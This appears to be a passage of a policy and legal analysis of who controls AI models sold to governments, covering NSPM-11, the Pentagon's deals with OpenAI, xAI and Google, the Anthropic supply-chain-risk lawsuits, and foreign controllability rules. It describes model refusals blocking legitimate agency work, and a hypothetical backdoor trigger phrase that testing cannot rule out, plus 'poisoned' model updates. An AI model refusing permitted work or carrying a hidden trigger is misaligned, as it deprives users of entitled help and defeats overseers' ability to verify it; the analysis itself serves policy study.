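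It is unclear whether a vendor could keep an off switch that it used only with the government's approval. The memorandum is most naturally read as allowing approval only for modifications, so a vendor could not keep the ability to disable a system at all. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a rule against disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval", which would allow such a switch.

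Section 2(c) refers to the vendor's "capability", and a vendor that runs the servers is able to cut off a model even if its contract forbids it. Read literally, the section would require the government to hold a copy of the weights and run it on machines that no company can shut down. Moving the model to a data centre owned by Amazon or Microsoft would not be enough, because they are commercial entities too. If a contractual promise satisfies section 2(c), vendors can keep hosting, and the government has to rely on penalties to deter them from breaking it.

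Removing the vendor's access can also make a system harder to correct. Suppose a developer discovers that a certain phrase makes its model ignore a safety instruction. It could add a filter within hours if the model ran on its own servers. But section 2(c) requires the government to know about and approve any material change to a system that forces depend on, and if the government holds the only running copy, its staff must install the fix. The memorandum defines controllability to include taking corrective action, so an agency that excludes the vendor needs engineers who can repair the model and officials who can approve repairs at night.

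The three instruments affect the vendor's five means of control quite differently:

| Vendor's means of control | Any-lawful-use clause | GSA draft of March 2026 | NSPM-11, section 2(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Removes limits on lawful uses | Removes them and overrides conflicting terms | Bars enforcement by cutting off the system |
| Runtime filters | Unclear | Bars refusals based on the vendor's own policies | Bars filters that let the vendor prevent or degrade use |
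| Trained-in refusals | Unclear; no express duty to retrain | Requires no retraining | Unclear if the government accepted the model with them |
| Updates | Leaves them with the vendor | Requires notice and an effort to provide a trial period | Requires approval of material changes |
| Hosting | Leaves it with the vendor | Leaves it with the vendor | Read literally, rules out servers a vendor can shut off |

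Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 requires the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. They can terminate for default or for convenience, which requires no fault by the company. The requirement also covers contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. This could matter for a model such as Anthropic's Claude, which the military used through the software company Palantir.

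The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" suggest that one refusal would not be enough. But the memorandum doesn't explain whether asking for limits in several negotiations would count as such a pattern, or whether only interfering with systems the company has already supplied would. Tillipman warned before NSPM-11 that if the government punishes companies for bargaining hard, others will accept whatever terms it demands. Section 3(b) could have that effect even if no agency ever uses it.

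An agency head may waive the penalty for up to a year at a time, for reasons such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Some exception of this kind is probably unavoidable, because an agency that relies heavily on a company's model may be unable to drop it quickly. As a result, the vendors with the most power to interfere may also be the hardest to punish.

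### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

In early 2026, all three companies accepted some version of the any-lawful-use standard for classified work, a standard Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that the standard hardly matters for unclassified work. The companies keep different amounts of control under their agreements, and the evidence for some agreements is better than for others.

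| | OpenAI | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses | Any lawful government purpose |
| Stated limits | Domestic surveillance, some uses in autonomous weapons, some high-stakes decisions | None public | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Runtime safeguards | OpenAI runs and updates them | Not public | Google reportedly adjusts them at the government's request |
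| Hosting | Cloud only | Not public | Access through an interface, including on Google's infrastructure |
| Main evidence | Contract excerpts that OpenAI published | A defense official | Press reports and a company statement |

By its own account, OpenAI kept the most control. It says it will not supply models without safeguards, that it can verify for itself whether the Pentagon respects its limits because it runs the classifiers, and that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, it published extra language against domestic surveillance. It also said it had been assured that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement.

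Much less is known about xAI's agreement with the Pentagon. A defense official confirmed it to Axios, in *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), but xAI did not respond to questions, and no contract text appears to be public. xAI has shown more interest in weapons work than its rivals. According to Axios, xAI and OpenAI were the only frontier laboratories to bid in the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software, and OpenAI's bid was limited to translating voice commands into digital instructions.

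Google's April agreement seems to leave the company with less control than OpenAI has. Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The contract denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google told the newspaper that it provides access to its commercial models with "industry-standard practices and terms", and that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

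MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes a similar sentence from the contract, which states that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" such purposes without appropriate oversight and control. Lawyers usually write "shall not" to prohibit something. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

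In *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, the Department of War describes its agreements with all eight companies on the Pentagon's classified networks as being for "lawful operational use" and promises an architecture that prevents dependence on one vendor. A wider choice of suppliers weakens each vendor's bargaining position, but it does not stop a vendor from switching off a model it hosts.

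### Why a buyer would insist

A weapon must not fail in wartime because its supplier has changed its mind. If a headquarters plans around a model and loses it during an operation, people could die while the staff looks for a replacement. In February 2026 Claude was the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems, and defense officials admitted to Axios that replacing it would be very difficult. A vendor in that position could affect a campaign just by ending its service.

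A vendor that can switch off a system remotely might do so for reasons unconnected with the military campaign. A foreign government could threaten its business abroad, or new owners could dislike the war. Employees can also apply pressure, as more than 600 people at Google did in April when they urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. An enemy can also exploit the off switch by bribing an engineer or breaking into the vendor's network. Even if nobody uses the switch, a commander who knows about it must keep a second system ready or rely less on the first.

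Supporters of the clauses also argue that an AI company that can forbid lawful military uses is making public policy without a public mandate, because nobody elects its executives. Voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can review what they do. In NSPM-11, Trump traces military authority from the "democratic process" through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission.

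These arguments support different contract terms. The danger of sudden failure is a reason to stop vendors from interrupting a system in use, as section 2(c) aims to do. It is a much weaker reason to reject limits that both sides agreed to in advance. A commander who knows from the day of purchase that a model won't select human targets can plan around that limit, as she does the range of an aircraft. The government needs the democratic argument to justify ruling out even agreed limits, as the any-lawful-use clause does.

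A contract could address the danger without an any-lawful-use clause. It could list the forbidden uses at signing, require the vendor to give several months' notice before changing filters or ending service, and keep the system running while an arbitrator with a security clearance settles any dispute. The Pentagon would know what it had bought and could not lose it overnight. However, a forbidden use could continue for weeks before the arbitrator stopped it.

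### Where the law is silent

A promise to use a model only lawfully adds little where the law sets no limit. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, and it is disputed how far the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, applies to such purchases. When analysts had to read these records themselves, an agency was limited by how few analysts it had. A language model can combine and summarise far more records, so this gap in the law matters more than it used to.

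A March addition to OpenAI's agreement narrowed such a gap. The language OpenAI first published barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities, but did not mention purchased data. The addition explicitly covers data bought commercially. But it forbids using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance and refers to "deliberate" tracking, so an agency that collected Americans' messages while investigating foreigners could argue that it had done neither.

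The limit on autonomous weapons is weaker. OpenAI's models may not independently direct such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so an autonomous weapon that had passed the required reviews might fall outside the ban. OpenAI also relies on hosting its models remotely, because it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Remote hosting is an obstacle for a drone whose communications are jammed, but a drone with a working data link could receive its targets from a model in a distant data centre.

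Laws and policies can also change during a contract. OpenAI says its agreement refers to the rules as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. Tillipman finds only limited support for this in the published text. The contract cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which supports OpenAI's reading, but the sentences that would settle whether later versions apply are not public. This could matter soon because Trump has ordered Hegseth to replace that version.

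Restating the law in a contract can still be useful. A vendor generally can't sue on behalf of citizens whose rights the government has violated, but as Tillipman points out, it could treat the violation as a breach of its own agreement and perhaps end the service. If the company learns of the violation, this gives it a practical remedy for conduct that a court might take years to rule on.

Someone also has to decide whether a use is lawful, but GSA's March draft did not define "lawful Government purpose" or name anyone to settle disagreements. For classified work, the government's lawyers usually decide first, and the public may never see their reasoning. NSPM-11 forbids surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful", but that wording could permit any surveillance that officials have authorised and consider legal. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing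 Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

An any-lawful-use clause can remove a check on unlawful use as well as lawful use. A classifier blocks requests whether or not a lawyer has approved them. If a unit started using a model to compile files on political opponents, a vendor-controlled filter might stop it, and cleared company staff might notice. If the vendor must adjust its filters on request and has no veto, officials who are breaking the law can request adjustments too. The Google employees warned Pichai that harmful uses of classified systems might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

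But the vendor is an unreliable check. It may see little of what happens on a classified network, and it can relax its limits to win the next contract. It can also block the harbour engineer as readily as the unit compiling files. An inspector general or a court could better judge what is lawful, but neither can stop a request as it arrives, as a filter can. Of the three companies, only OpenAI says publicly that it kept control of such filters. It signed its agreement more than three months before NSPM-11, and if agencies apply section 2(c) literally, they will have to take that control away.

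## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a risk to national security, even though Anthropic had less technical control over its government models than OpenAI says it kept over its own. OpenAI had accepted a contract term allowing its models to be used for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic had insisted on two exceptions. In the lawsuits that followed, Anthropic and the Pentagon had to explain publicly who can control an AI model once a government has it, and two federal courts reached opposite results.

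### The two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputed. Anthropic's usage policy for national security work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

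At first the Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

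Amodei gave a different reason for each exception. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He told Michael that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's military expertise. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Anthropic also defended the limits on principle, saying that giving them up would "contradict our deeply held values".

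The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would have to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation and wait for an answer.

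In a second incident that added to the distrust, an Anthropic executive questioned a Pentagon contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeal by the AI news site Bot Mutiny, Anthropic put into the record press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The California record does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's reliability, the law or something else, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation.

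### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential rather than as a risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

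Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. Hegseth then directed his department to make the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this last order.

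Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines a supply chain risk more broadly, and challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and did so on 9 March.

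Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic learned of the formal designation. He sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Michael had set out the government's reasons in a memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations.

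According to the California record, Anthropic had very little control over Claude Gov. The commercial version of Claude has runtime safeguards that can sometimes block harmful requests, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. The company had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions and could not directly see whether the Pentagon respected them.

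Anthropic also could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was in use, and the model does not change by itself. Anthropic could not patch Claude like ordinary software, so it had to train a replacement to change the model's behaviour. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test the replacement before the Pentagon decided whether to install it.

Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector business, who had an interest in the outcome. But the government did not contradict him and relied on his description of the testing in its own argument.

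| Michael's concern | What the California record showed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic disables or alters Claude during an operation | The company had no access to deployed models | Little, as long as the system stays set up this way |
| Claude degrades as Anthropic adds new data | Deployed models do not change | A replacement may behave differently |
| Backdoors | No evidence of any means of remote access | Training could make the model respond to a secret trigger |
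| Hidden biases | The Pentagon tested each model, and offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate | A bias could appear only in situations nobody tested |
| A veto over operations | Two contractual limits that Anthropic could not enforce technically | A dispute over breach of contract |

The government changed its argument as this evidence came in. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" replacement, secretly trained to act on the company's moral and policy judgments.

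This change makes the original explanation for the designation less credible. But the newer argument is technically stronger, because Anthropic trains every version of Claude and nobody can fully check the result.

### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, but the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still lawfully move to other vendors. The administration then removed the label and took other steps so that government employees and contractors could keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

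On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the important facts are undisputed, on most of its claims. She rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had played no part in the measures or had taken only interim steps.

Lin held that Anthropic's conduct did not fall under Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

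She also found that Hegseth had skipped safeguards in the law. It required him to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. In his letters, he stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Anthropic also had no chance to respond before the government acted, when it could have corrected the mistake about remote access.

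Lin's free speech finding, the most serious for the government, was that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen, and the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms privately. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If that were true, accepting the terms would not have removed the risk.

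Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the parallel appeal, agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security." But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the vendor of an essential system keeps control over its lawful uses.

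### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

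On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The 2018 act covers dangers from more than adversaries. The majority read it to mean that a risk exists if "any person" could "manipulate" how a product is built or works and so stop it from functioning, even with no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas as accepting that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" but writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

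Anthropic told the court that it had no backdoor or remote "kill switch", but the majority's reasoning did not depend on one. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail, a passage quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

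The majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" without first examining every contractor's use of Claude. It found that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected it on 3 June. It agreed that free-speech law protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

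Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. The word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

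Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that training counts as manipulation, the 2018 act could apply to any developer, and a secretary could decide which to exclude. The majority would answer that Anthropic's case involved more than ordinary refusals, since the company had declined a term the Pentagon considered essential. But other vendors can't easily tell from the majority's definition which training choices would count as manipulation.

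### Why the courts differed

| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Who can pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the conduct must be hostile | No |
| What control did Anthropic have? | None over deployed models | Training of each new version |
| Did the Pentagon have to examine milder measures? | Yes, and it had not | It could choose a clean break |
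| Was notice after the decision enough? | No, nothing was urgent | Yes, given the need to act quickly |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Both courts could be right about the meaning of "supply chain risk". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, but it applied a different definition.

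The courts also judged different measures. Lin reviewed a ban covering agencies with no national security role and an order against unrelated private business, neither of which is easy to explain as protection for military systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is much closer to what a customer would do after a failed negotiation.

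The two courts also had different records before them. The section 3252 designation rested on Michael's memorandum, and Lin found that the government had abandoned the memorandum's main point. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the Pentagon had also heard and rejected Anthropic's objections. The majority relied on the one kind of control Anthropic undoubtedly has, its training of the model.

The courts' views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile, because both courts considered much the same events. The ultimatum supports the majority, because on 24 February Hegseth threatened the designation specifically if Anthropic refused the contract term, and he carried out the threat when it did. Michael's memorandum supports Lin, because he counted the company's public statements as part of the risk. Officials could easily have had both motives. The legal question is whether they would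 have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private, and the evidence that they would have is stronger for the exclusion from Pentagon systems than for the government-wide ban.

The judges also disagreed about what the government may do to a vendor it distrusts. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, but wanted the government to have some concrete reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its product before labeling the company a threat. The majority let Hegseth weigh the danger, which no one could measure.

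### The case since September

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe narrower threats.

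The full D.C. Circuit seems fairly likely to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. No decision on the petition appears to be public as of early December 2026.

Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 act stands, and Claude remains excluded from Pentagon systems. Lin's ruling set aside the section 3252 designation and blocked the government-wide ban, so civilian agencies may still use Claude. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors serving both the Pentagon and civilian agencies assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

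### Locking the vendor out does not settle the problem

At the time of the designation, Claude Gov already met much of what Trump would demand three months later in section 2(c) of NSPM-11. Anthropic could not disable the model, degrade it or change it without the Pentagon's approval. Michael still feared what Anthropic might have put into the model before delivering it, and no later restriction on access can remove that risk.

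Suppose a developer trains a model to give subtly wrong answers when a request contains a certain three-word phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such phrases, so a tester who tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all. Inspecting the model's internals or training data might reveal the trigger sooner, but could not prove that no trigger exists. The trigger would still work for anyone who knows the phrase, even if the developer could no longer reach the model.

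The Pentagon could protect itself for a while by keeping a version it had already tested. Lin similarly found no emergency because the Pentagon decides when to install a replacement. But a military that never replaces its model falls behind, which is what the majority meant by "trapped in amber". Control over updates gives the Pentagon time to test new models, but Hegseth's 30-day target for them takes most of that time away.

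A model's refusals can cause problems even when its vendor is loyal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected malice. If a model refuses a commander's urgent request, the commander loses its help whatever the developer intended. This is the best argument for the majority's view that motive is irrelevant, but it applies to every company that trains refusals into its models, including the ones the Pentagon chose instead.

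### Inspection or trust

A buyer that cannot verify a model's training can either demand a system it can inspect well enough to reduce its uncertainty, or buy from a vendor it trusts and accept the uncertainty.

Inspection would have required more from Anthropic than a model to test. The Pentagon could have required the training records, sent cleared auditors to the company's offices, and run each new version beside the old one on the same classified tasks to look for unexplained differences. It could also have kept the old version ready in case the new one failed. These measures would have made a hidden change harder to carry out and easier to notice, though they would not have proved that a model had none. The Pentagon could have applied the same rules to every vendor. Inspection would have caused delays, taken up the time of scarce experts, and required access to secrets that the vendor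 may not want to share.

Governments constantly rely on trust, which is quicker and cheaper than verification. A security clearance, for example, is a judgment that someone will probably not betray secrets, which no test can prove. A buyer can also reasonably consider what a supplier says about itself. Amodei had written that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. An official might reasonably wonder whether people with such strong convictions would let them influence the next model's training, and would not need proof that they planned to do so before preferring another supplier.

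But agreement to a contract term is weak evidence of what is in a model. A company that intended to poison its product would have good reason to sign, and one that openly refuses has told the buyer where they disagree. The Pentagon also had more direct evidence about Anthropic, including the long vetting, the tests of each version and its own audit of the company's existing software for malicious intrusions. The government did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

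The record shows that the Pentagon chose mainly by trust, which it judged mainly by whether a company would accept its terms. It still tested each version of Claude before installing it, but no test result led to Anthropic's exclusion, and Lin found no sign that officials had considered a milder measure. After the government gave up its claim about remote access, its remaining argument was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Meanwhile, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI, which by its own account hosts its models and runs their filters, and so has more power to interrupt a mission than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

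The government's later conduct was not fully consistent with distrust of the company as a whole. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA had begun using it. Lin thought no government would do this if it feared sabotage. A more charitable explanation is that defensive cyber security, the purpose Anthropic announced for Mythos, did not conflict with either of the two prohibitions. The government offered no evidence for this or any other explanation.

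Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that Anthropic's own testing supported this. The Pentagon could have checked his claim by running simulated missions and counting how often Claude chose the wrong target, but Lin's order mentions no such test. If Claude had failed, the prohibition would not have deprived the Pentagon of anything it could safely use. A pass would have removed Anthropic's technical argument for the prohibition, leaving the company to defend it on principle alone.

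## What other governments require

China, the European Union and the United Kingdom also require technology that they can control, but they differ in what must be controllable, who gets access to it and whom the rules exclude. France has no general rulebook as detailed as theirs, but its actions show how a government pursues military AI that no foreigner can withdraw.

| Buyer | What must be controllable | Who gets access | Whom the rules keep out |
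|---|---|---|---|
| China, bank rules of 2014 | A bank's computer technology and its supply | The bank and state regulators | Mainly foreign suppliers unwilling to share their technology |
| European Union, civilian high-risk AI | The operation of each system | Regulators, and public buyers if their contracts provide for it | Nobody in particular |
| United Kingdom, defence | The operation and effects of each system | The defence ministry, as far as its contracts allow | Nobody outright |
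| France, defence | Design, operation and dependence on others | The armed forces ministry | Suppliers it does not trust |

### China: "secure and controllable"

China's best-documented controllability rules applied to banks and predate today's AI. On 3 September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission told banks to adopt "secure and controllable" technology, and on 26 December it and the industry ministry issued detailed guidelines. The guidelines were still not public the following March, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015), but they reportedly required suppliers to file their source code.

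Chen, Han and Zhang, lawyers at the firm King & Wood Mallesons, explain that technology met the standard if it let a bank control three kinds of risk:

- Technical risk: a bank must not lose its ability to identify, monitor and control risks because of a product it uses, and the supplier must give it the knowledge and tools to do so.
- Outsourcing risk: relying on contractors must not cost the bank its own skills, interrupt its business or leak its data.
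- Supply chain risk: the bank must not lose repairs or upgrades because a supplier withdraws or asserts its intellectual property.

This is close to what Trump demanded of AI vendors more than eleven years later. In both cases the user must be able to monitor and correct the system, and no outsider should be able to take it away.

The Chinese regulators also set a quota requiring 75% of the technology in use at banks to be secure and controllable by the end of 2019. Out-Law, a legal news service, collected press reports of narrower targets, which covered all new desktop computers, at least half of new anti-virus software and 80% of new air conditioning for machine rooms. The air conditioning target could help protect banks from outages, but not from spying. The breadth of the quotas supports the view in Mondaq's *International IT companies face continuing headwinds in China* that the rules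 reflected real distrust of foreign products and almost certainly also an effort to help Chinese ones.

Foreign governments and companies objected strongly. According to Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions* (2015), the rules appeared to require suppliers of certain products to disclose source code to the Chinese authorities, use intellectual property owned or controlled by a Chinese person or company, and do research in China. President Obama raised the matter with President Xi. Edward Snowden had disclosed that American spy agencies planted code in exported technology, which gave China a serious reason for its distrust. The regulators still suspended the rules in 2015 and promised to amend and reissue them, according to iTnews' *China suspends invasive cyber security rules*.

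Suppliers also could not tell exactly what would satisfy the regulators. Chen and colleagues found no criteria for "independent control" in the guidelines. Some took it to mean buying Chinese products, while others thought a foreign company could qualify by sharing its intellectual property or forming a joint venture. "Controllable" was therefore vague in the same way as a demand on AI vendors that doesn't specify an off switch, a log or a right to retrain.

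Demanding source code would also achieve less with AI than with banking software, because a function hidden in a language model would usually be in its weights, not its code.

Beijing kept the idea after suspending the bank rules. Since December 2023, an official evaluation centre has published lists of "secure and reliable" processors and operating systems for state buyers, and the first list contained only Chinese suppliers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services for the public encourage developers to use "secure and trustworthy" chips, software, computing power and data. For AI, the standard covers the chips and software a model runs on as well as the model itself. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on American chips still depends on a foreign supplier.

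Much less is public about China's army. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government called for weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. But the paper is a diplomatic document that doesn't specify what purchasing officers should test, and no Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09 appears to be public. Reuters reported in October 2025 that several army tenders from that year referred to DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. If the army builds on DeepSeek, it has no foreign vendor to exclude, and outsiders can see little of how it checks the resulting systems.

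### The European Union: oversight of civilian systems

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include many government tasks, such as deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits or helping to examine asylum applications.

The person overseeing the system must be able to:

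- understand its abilities and limits and monitor its operation
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 is more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a product that can't be stopped would clearly violate it. But people who know about automation bias can still be subject to it, and Article 14 sets no minimum review time and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

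These duties do not apply yet. They would have applied to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The AI Act will not apply to the armed forces even then, as long as they use a system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers a private contractor's targeting software as well as an army's own. If a police force later uses the same software to search for suspects, the Act applies, and the police have to make sure the software complies. The Act justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that each member state is responsible for its own national security. As a result, the EU's most detailed rules on human oversight don't cover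 the uses in which a mistake is most likely to kill someone.

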